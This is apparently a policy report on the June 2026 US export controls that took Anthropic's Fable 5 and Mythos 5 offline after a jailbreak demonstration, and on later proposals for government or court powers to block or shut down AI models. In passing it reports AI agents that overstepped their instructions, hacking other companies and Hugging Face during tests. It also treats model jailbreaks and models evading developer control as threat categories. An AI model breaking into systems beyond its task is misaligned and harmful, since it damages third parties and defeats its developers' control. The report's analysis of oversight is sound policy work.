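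Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side says the ultimatum came at 1 p.m., when a caller gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Both sides agree that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued against the decision. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

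At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

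### What the two sides disagreed about

The government's public case rested mainly on Anthropic's response to the warning. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and by then an adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the government and the company had demonstrated a jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused either to fix it or to pull the model. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Senior officials called export controls a last resort. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another source told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the fault or pause access.

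That trust was already low. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get the earlier Mythos model. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The Washington Post, which Herrera and Nolan cite, reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

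There is also a better argument for intervention than the ones officials stressed. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, points out that Anthropic had itself decided Mythos 5 was too dangerous to release publicly. The case for selling Fable 5 therefore rested on its safeguards. If they were easy to get past, the public had a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to sell to them.

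Anthropic replied that the safeguards were not easy to bypass in any way that mattered. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The model had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, that probably no developer could achieve perfect resistance, and that it had said so when it released the model. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government held every company to this standard.

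Later tests supported the claim that the finding was narrow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could write the same code, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also said that it sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's researchers had got into this margin without reaching anything the safeguards are meant to protect.

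Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but an outside expert who read Amazon's report agreed. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response was out of proportion. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting the company, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, though it is unclear how many had seen the evidence.

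The comparison with weaker models shows that Amazon's demonstration did little harm, but someone who can make Fable 5 find minor flaws might, with more work, make it find serious ones. AISI had taken two days to extend a jailbreak from single questions to multi-step actions. The government could have made this argument with its own evidence, but it published none.

Even agreement on the evidence might not have settled the dispute. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, separates two tests that a government might apply. The first is whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do, which is the marginal risk that Anthropic kept citing. The second is only whether the model has a sensitive ability. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at that level would have to go through the administration.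 To an official who reasons this way, a weak demonstration still matters if the model behind the safeguards is strong. Hoefer thinks there are serious arguments for the second test, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. The second test is also easier to administer, and could cover nearly every frontier model.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of jailbreaks, partly so that companies and governments can discuss them in the same terms. The scale includes the first test, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools scores 0, however easy it is to use. In Anthropic's example, a user tricks a model into finding Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have scored high in December 2021, before anyone could detect the flaw, but it scores 0 today because every scanner finds it. An official who adopted this scale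 would accept Anthropic's side of the June argument.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can build. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed out of the negotiations to reduce friction, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

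On June 26 Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners" but kept the controls on Fable 5. The version with weaker safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the main concern was who could use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

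He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests from ordinary programmers. Alongside the fix, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
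- quick warnings about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work on a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic presented these as its own proposals, some of which built on work it already did with the government. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote of working with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In September he told an interviewer that Anthropic had "done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). This suggests that the government had set terms. The government never published a standard for lifting the controls, and the new classifier could not have met a demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass.

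### A power borrowed from export law

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It usually makes a new rule by publishing a proposal and inviting comments. It can skip this process by sending an "is-informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. The requirement applies at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. No previously known letter was as broad as Anthropic's, which covered every foreign national in the world and a product that had been under no export restriction.

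Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One covers military-intelligence uses and users in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and the other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On the first, Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence in such countries would use the models. He did not say which uses he had in mind or why a French engineer should need a licence.

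The deeper doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export, so giving secret blueprints to a foreign engineer in Texas would count. A foreigner who types a question to Fable 5 receives an answer, while the weights and source code stay with Anthropic. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

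The House seems to have had the same doubt. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. Legislators sometimes pass a law merely to remove doubt, so the bill is not conclusive evidence of a gap.

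The government could first reply that giving someone access to a model might amount to releasing its technology, because a rival could extract the technology through distillation. In distillation, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can, with effort, work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

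Rozenshtein suggests the second, that some of the model's answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. This fits the worry about a jailbreak much better, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no category of answers. Weights would be easiest to control, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect few people besides the company's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

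Rozenshtein still considers the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

The power was also a poor fit for the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's passport, it could have obeyed the letter by cutting off foreigners and kept selling Fable 5 to every US citizen, including any who wanted to break into a bank's network. A Canadian hospital using the model to secure its own network would have lost access. Anthropic took the model offline for everyone only because it could not tell which users were foreign.

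### Questions in Congress and a lawsuit

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked which tests the decision was based on, who ran them, whether other public models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had held the consultation and given the public notice that the 2018 act requires before the government controls an emerging technology.

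At a July House hearing covered by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, because that review process applies to licence applications. He denied that a phone call had prompted the letter, saying "It was based on our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce.

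An evaluation could have existed before Jassy's call, since Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. But Anthropic reports that CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If that report is accurate, the risk Kessler meant may have come from the underlying model, or CAISI may have formed its view of the safeguards only after the order. Outsiders cannot tell without seeing the evaluation.

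Members of both parties criticised the bureau's approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler said that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route in the June 2 executive order.

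No court had publicly ruled on the letter by early December 2026. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government on June 23 and asked a federal court in Washington to strike the order down. It argued that Commerce had exceeded the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls, which left the court little to strike down. Whether the act permits such an order remains unsettled, and the bureau could send another developer the same kind of letter.

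### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only about 20 companies, at the White House's request. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". The government's later list of withheld records supports his account.

OpenAI did not think its model had reached the danger level that would justify holding it back. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that the strongest version found bugs in two web browsers and some components of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI added that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model. It accepted the limit because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release.

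CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved a broad launch, which OpenAI set for July 9. A White House official disputed the claim of approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted". The official was legally correct, since OpenAI had received no known order. But the request had kept GPT-5.6 from the general public for about two weeks, nearly as long as the export controls had kept Fable 5 offline.

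### Security or politics

On one reading, the June order shows that the will to stop a model had existed all along. An administration that had promised to free AI companies from regulation acted about a day after Jassy's call, without waiting for proof or a suitable law. It did so against a company valued at $965 billion, whose product had hundreds of millions of users.

The first three days are harder to fit into this reading. AISI's jailbreak had been in the system card since June 9, and it appeared to go further than Amazon's. The government had known the release was coming, but it acted only when the head of a major company called a cabinet member, which is a poor way to find out which models are dangerous.

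The other reading is that the order continued a political fight between the administration and Anthropic. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never put on an American company. When the export controls came, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, presented them as proof that he had been right. The government reportedly had no plans to impose such controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

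In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (Fortune, 2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record for its actions "slim". The case concerned decisions made in February and March, mostly by another department, so it cannot prove why Commerce acted in June. But it makes the government's unexplained security concerns about Anthropic harder to take on trust.

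Some evidence counts against a purely political motive. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, the NSA had wanted controls before Fable 5 was released publicly, and Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days. The administration also restrained OpenAI, whose chief executive had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit a week earlier. But it made a request of OpenAI, whereas it gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline and threatened prosecution. The best explanation is probably that officials feared the models' cyber abilities, and that their distrust of Anthropic made them act faster and more harshly. A published threshold would have let outsiders check this by comparing the two companies' models.

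Neither reading has much to do with alignment. When Lutnick wrote that the talks had ensured "alignment", he meant agreement across the US government. The fear in June was that people would misuse the models. There is no public sign that Commerce sent OpenAI a similar letter after its models hacked Hugging Face in July, though a ban on foreign customers would not have prevented a break-in during a company's own tests. Amazon could show officials a jailbreak, whereas an admission that nobody can verify a model's alignment comes with no such demonstration. Anthropic had published such admissions for months without any official acting on them.

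## Proposals to let governments or courts block a model

When Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, California already had a frontier AI law in force and New York had passed one, but neither law would have let the state stop the model. Over the following months, advisers to California Governor Gavin Newsom, a committee of British MPs, members of Congress and Anthropic all proposed new powers to block a model or shut it down. The proposals differ mainly in who would decide and how much danger the government would have to prove first.

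### What state laws can punish

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In California, these developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. They must tell law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent threat, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law also protects employees who report certain risks. Ziosi and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, call this approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims.

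Neither California nor New York requires approval before a release or a waiting period after a developer publishes its report. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendments dropped that rule. California's legislature removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 to satisfy opponents.

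California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, such as breaking its own framework or failing to report an incident. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the hypothetical release described earlier, selling the model a year sooner was worth $2 billion. If the developer skipped safeguards its framework required, a $1 million fine would be 0.05% of that gain.

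A state can also sue under other laws once something has gone wrong. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' story in Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). A developer that expects such suits has a reason to be careful, but this one came months after the attacks.

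### The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024

California's legislature had earlier passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047. Before training a model, developers would have had to write safety protocols, build in a way to shut the model down, and assess its risks. Outside auditors would have checked their compliance every year, and the attorney general could have demanded the unredacted audit reports. The bill would also have prohibited the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Developers would not have needed an agency's approval before releasing a model, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction to stop one.

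Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also thought it ignored where companies used a model, so a large model doing something trivial would face the same standards as one making critical decisions. He wanted rules based on more evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

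The first objection has weakened, because the most serious known incidents of 2026 involved the largest companies' models. The second applies better to misuse and everyday harms than to loss of control, because an agent that leaves its assigned environment also leaves the setting in which its owner considered it harmless. To gather evidence, Newsom asked a group of researchers for a report, and SB 53 was based on their recommendations. By September 2026 he had decided he needed to go further.

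### California reconsiders a shutdown power

State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 18, cites apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, in consultation with national experts. The agency had to consider four ideas:

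- placing independent verification organisations, meaning approved outside auditors, inside large developers' laboratories;
- having those auditors verify the frameworks, reports and risk assessments that companies must file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works;
- adding loss-of-control incidents to the list of events that companies must report.

Newsom's order imposed no requirements on developers. It did revive parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

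California released the recommendations on November 18. They include mandatory baseline standards, set by the state rather than companies, and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Companies would have to show that they can shut a model down, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

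CalMatters describes the shutdown order as a power for cases when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. It would therefore do little about a model that has not yet caused trouble, even if its developer admits it cannot verify the model's alignment. The mandatory standards could do more, depending on what they contain. A standard could require developers to provide evidence of alignment before release, but nobody yet knows how to meet such a standard.

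Some less prominent recommendations would affect whether officials learn of a problem in time. Companies would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, because an auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure" to keep AI companies willing to work with them.

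None of this was law in early December. Legislators could begin introducing bills on December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority".

### Anthropic's letter and OpenAI's letter

Both companies sent Newsom recommendations while his experts were working. Anthropic's letter of October 15 is unusual because a developer asks for a procedure that could stop its own products. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* AI models, sets out the steps:

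1. Independent evaluators examine a company's models and report any risks they find to the attorney general.
2. The attorney general decides whether there is a near-term risk of catastrophic harm.
3. If so, the attorney general can ask a court to pause the model.
4. The court can stop its release, its use inside the company, or further work on it.

In the earlier example, government testers found that a model could guide a gang into a hospital's network, but they could only warn the developer and other officials. Under Anthropic's plan, evaluators would take such a finding to the attorney general, who could go to court but would first have to decide whether breaking into one hospital was catastrophic. The court's power over internal use also matters because several of the 2026 break-ins happened during companies' own tests, a stage the EU's AI Act may not cover.

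Anthropic also wants safety auditors to work inside the leading companies, paid from a state-run fund that the companies contribute to. Large developers would have to report publicly on risk at least twice a year.

In the letter, Anthropic accepts that each of the top developers needs a quick way to turn its models off. But it warned that requiring kill switches for whole models could give officials a "false sense of reassurance", according to the Reuters report *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Rozen, 2026). It prefers narrower steps, such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer. When one customer misuses a model, these steps do much less damage than a full shutdown because other customers keep their access. The narrower steps are a poor remedy for misalignment, because a fault in the weights is present in every copy of the model,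 and disabling one agent leaves it in all the others. Neither kind of switch would work on a copy that someone had downloaded or stolen.

OpenAI's letter of October 20 backed shutdown controls and auditors inside companies but did not back court orders to block risky models, according to Politico's reporting, which Stanciuc cites. A shutdown control is useful once a model is running and something has gone wrong. If no government or court could block a release, a company could launch a model despite its auditors' objections. There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's approach, because officials can see an emergency once it happens but can only predict a danger beforehand, and a judge may be badly placed to choose between two experts' predictions. However, anyone deciding whether to release an unverified model has only predictions to rely on.

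### The draft federal bill

Politico obtained a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress and reported on it on October 16. Under the bill, officials could keep a model off the market or halt its use only where it created a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

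Politico noted that the language mirrors that of California's SB 53. However, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", and the draft replaces "material" with "imminent". The draft also omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which SB 53 covers.

Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its models. The company could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This would be weaker protection than the state-run fund Anthropic proposed to Newsom the day before Politico's story, because a company could still choose a more lenient evaluator next time. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell Commerce. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the department would then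 have to convince a federal judge in Washington, DC, to block the model. No other federal department or agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

Other members of Congress have proposed letting officials act against a model without suing first. In September a bipartisan group of senators was debating a bill that would let the government block models it considered unsafe and let companies then challenge the decision in federal court. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in the House in July, would let officials order companies to shut down models that endanger human life or the economy. If an agency can act before going to court, the model stays off the market during the company's challenge unless a judge intervenes, whereas it can stay on sale during the case if the agency must sue first.

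California also has a proposed ballot measure that would create a commission to certify regulated AI companies every year, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*. Companies would notify the commission before expanding a model's capabilities, and the commission could delay the expansion in limited circumstances. Of these proposals, this measure comes closest to requiring approval before release.

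| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What would justify it | Is "we cannot verify alignment" enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A court, at the attorney general's request | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | Perhaps, with other evidence |
| California's 2026 recommendations | State officials | An emergency | No |
| Anthropic's letter | A court, at the attorney general's request | A near-term risk of catastrophic harm | No |
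| Anthropic's federal draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the threshold | No |
| Senate proposal | The federal government, subject to court challenge | A finding that the model is unsafe | Depends on the definition |
| California ballot measure | A state commission | Limited grounds for delay, or imminent catastrophic harm | Depends on the grounds for delay |

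### Whether an unverified model could be an imminent risk

If Commerce asked a judge to block a model because its developer admits that nobody can verify its alignment, the judge would want to know what the model is about to do, to whom and how likely it is. The admission does not establish any of this. The company's lawyers could also present its own risk report. Anthropic, for example, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low" in August 2026, and Commerce would have to show that the true risk was high enough to be imminent.

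The hypothetical release illustrates the size of that gap. Experts put the probability of a $1 trillion disaster between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and an early release was worth $2 billion to the developer. The bill gives no probability for "imminent". If a judge required at least 1 in 10 and Commerce could prove only 1 in 10,000, it would need evidence that raised the probability a thousandfold.

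Even if the experts settled their disagreement in the government's favour and agreed that the probability of disaster was 1 in 100, the model would still go on sale, because that is below the fixed minimum probability. The expected loss would be $10 billion, five times the developer's gain, but the minimum applies however large the disaster. A judge applying an "unreasonable risk" standard, like the one in SB 1047, could instead weigh the size of the possible disaster against the benefit of releasing the model now.

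The word "imminent" might have a looser meaning. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land, the US Supreme Court read it to require a threat that exists now, even if the harm comes later. In the draft bill, "imminent" describes the risk, not the harm, so Commerce could argue that a model with a dangerous fault poses an imminent risk from the day of its release. That argument would help if evaluators had found the fault, but not if the developer had only admitted that it cannot show there is no fault.

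The summer's break-ins would probably not have met the test either. Models really did overstep their instructions, but officials would have had to connect the break-ins to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Misuse could meet the test more easily. If somebody published a universal jailbreak for a model that gives expert help with biological weapons, and police knew that people were trying to make such a weapon, Commerce could name the weapon, the people and the method.

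There is a good argument for a high bar, because blocking a model used by hundreds of millions of people would disrupt their work, and a vague standard would let officials punish a company they disliked. A federal judge had already found in August that the Pentagon did this to Anthropic. But requiring officials to go before a judge protects companies from much of this abuse, and Congress could keep that requirement while choosing a lower standard than imminence.

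### A company that drafts its own test

Safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill, arguing that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reported on October 20 in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise it.

Neely (2026), who advises companies on AI governance, objects more generally in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that a regulated company tends to set a standard it can meet. He expects the definitions, the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent" to matter more than the headline threshold. He also credits Anthropic, because he considers a test that a court can enforce far more useful than a page of voluntary principles. He notes that setting a threshold for blocking releases does not mean accepting smaller harms.

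Anthropic replied that the draft contained nothing new. A spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating to federal and state lawmakers since June. The company could add that it knows better than most legislators what an evaluation can show, and that the bill would bind its competitors too.

Federal law has no power written specifically for blocking AI models, so the bill's court procedure would be a gain. However, the clause that stops other agencies from suspending a model appears to rule out another order like the one that took Fable 5 offline. Commerce issued that order itself, but under the bill it would have to go to court first. The order was a poor fit for the danger and its legal basis was doubtful, but it worked within hours. The bill's procedure is more careful, but an unverified model would almost never trigger it. Congress could preserve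 a way to act quickly by letting officials impose a short emergency pause, with a hearing before a judge within days.

### Britain's missing power and its preference for agreement

British officials have even less power to block a model. In their November report, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. They also found that developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release. They warn that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". If AISI judged a model too dangerous to sell and its developer disagreed, the developer could still sell it.

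The MPs want legislation to close each gap. They also suggest a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, a digital rights framework, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. They think none of these would be enough alone. A duty to prevent harm, for instance, could make a company liable after a disaster without giving anyone the power to stop the release that caused it. The committee insists that ministers who answer to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable, which would take the final judgement away from developers.

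Parliament would also have to decide who holds the power to block a model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found in September that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates their work.

Business Quarter reported in December that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, prefers to seek international principles first and has indicated that a dedicated British AI bill should come later. One practical reason for this order is that a British ban, like a European one, could not stop a company from developing a model abroad. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the strongest models.

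Principles would not give AISI the right to see a model or give ministers the right to block one. Britain would need a statute for both, which it could write without waiting for other countries to agree. The committee is already taking evidence on a global convention that Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. At the current pace, developers could release several more generations of frontier models before ministers decide whether they want the power to block them.

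## US federal policy from the 2023 calls for licensing to 2026

People have asked Congress for a power to block AI models since May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive asked senators to create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable models. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. Federal policy rested on voluntary agreements, export rules written for other products, and executive orders, which a new president can cancel in a day.

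### The requests of May 2023

Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He called government regulation "critical" for reducing the risks of more powerful models. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of the hearing, contains a fairly detailed plan. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English, and Altman proposed:

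- a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take the licence away;
- specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers;
- audits by independent experts, who would check whether the model met the safety thresholds.

Under this plan, a model that failed a test would have stayed off the market even if no one had proved that it would cause harm. But a model can pass a fixed list of tests and still be unverified, so the agency could have licensed models that their developers admitted they could not show to be safe.

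Senators from both parties liked the idea. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence. The law firm Pillsbury counted Graham and three Democrats, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, as supporters of a federal AI agency. Another witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a review like the FDA's before any product reached 100 million people. Developers would have to make a safety case, and a monitoring agency could recall products.

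IBM's Christina Montgomery disagreed. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses, and thought existing regulators could enforce them. She worried that creating a new agency would delay action on current harms. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she could not imagine a licensing scheme able to cover such a vast technology.

In his answer to Hirono, Altman narrowed his proposal considerably. He did not think the models of 2023 needed a licensing agency, but he wanted one as developers approached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He said reaching that point might take a long time. His answer was consistent with asking Congress to prepare early, but it also gave legislators a reason to delay.

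Two weeks later, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 scientists, researchers and executives signed, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023), though Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, did not. The statement was short enough for people with very different politics to sign, and it proposed no policy, so a senator could agree with all of it and still oppose a licence, an agency or a mandatory test.

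### Pledges and bills that never reached a vote

President Biden's White House first sought voluntary commitments from AI companies. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight, including internal and outside security testing of their systems. *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, describes the commitments as non-binding. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the administration promised to follow them with an executive order and to pursue bipartisan legislation. The order came three months later, but no such legislation followed.

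In 2023, Congress came closest to Altman's plan on September 8, when Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who had chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license AI developers. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, but no licensing bill emerged.

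Part of the trouble was the framework's breadth. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed its five parts: licensing, legal liability for harm, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Each part affected different companies and committees. CSET also noted that Congress would first have to define the key elements of licensing.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held closed forums with executives, researchers and campaigners in autumn 2023. In May 2024 he and three other senators published a roadmap that called for $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and left safety legislation to the committees.

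In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, sponsored by John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill relied on reporting and on companies certifying their own compliance, and would not have required licences. The full Senate never voted on it. In December 2024 Mitt Romney, who was retiring, and four other senators introduced a stricter bill, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most capable models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks. Both bills expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

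These bills failed without a majority ever having to take a position on licensing. Members agreed that AI was dangerous in some way, but not on who should hold licensing power or which models it should cover. They also had a presidential election ahead of them and no AI disaster to force a decision. At the 2023 hearing, Kennedy had asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might damage it by regulating anyway, and legislators who believed that had a defensible reason to wait.

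### The October 2023 order

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 was the first federal measure to compel frontier developers to tell the government about their models. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) targets "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

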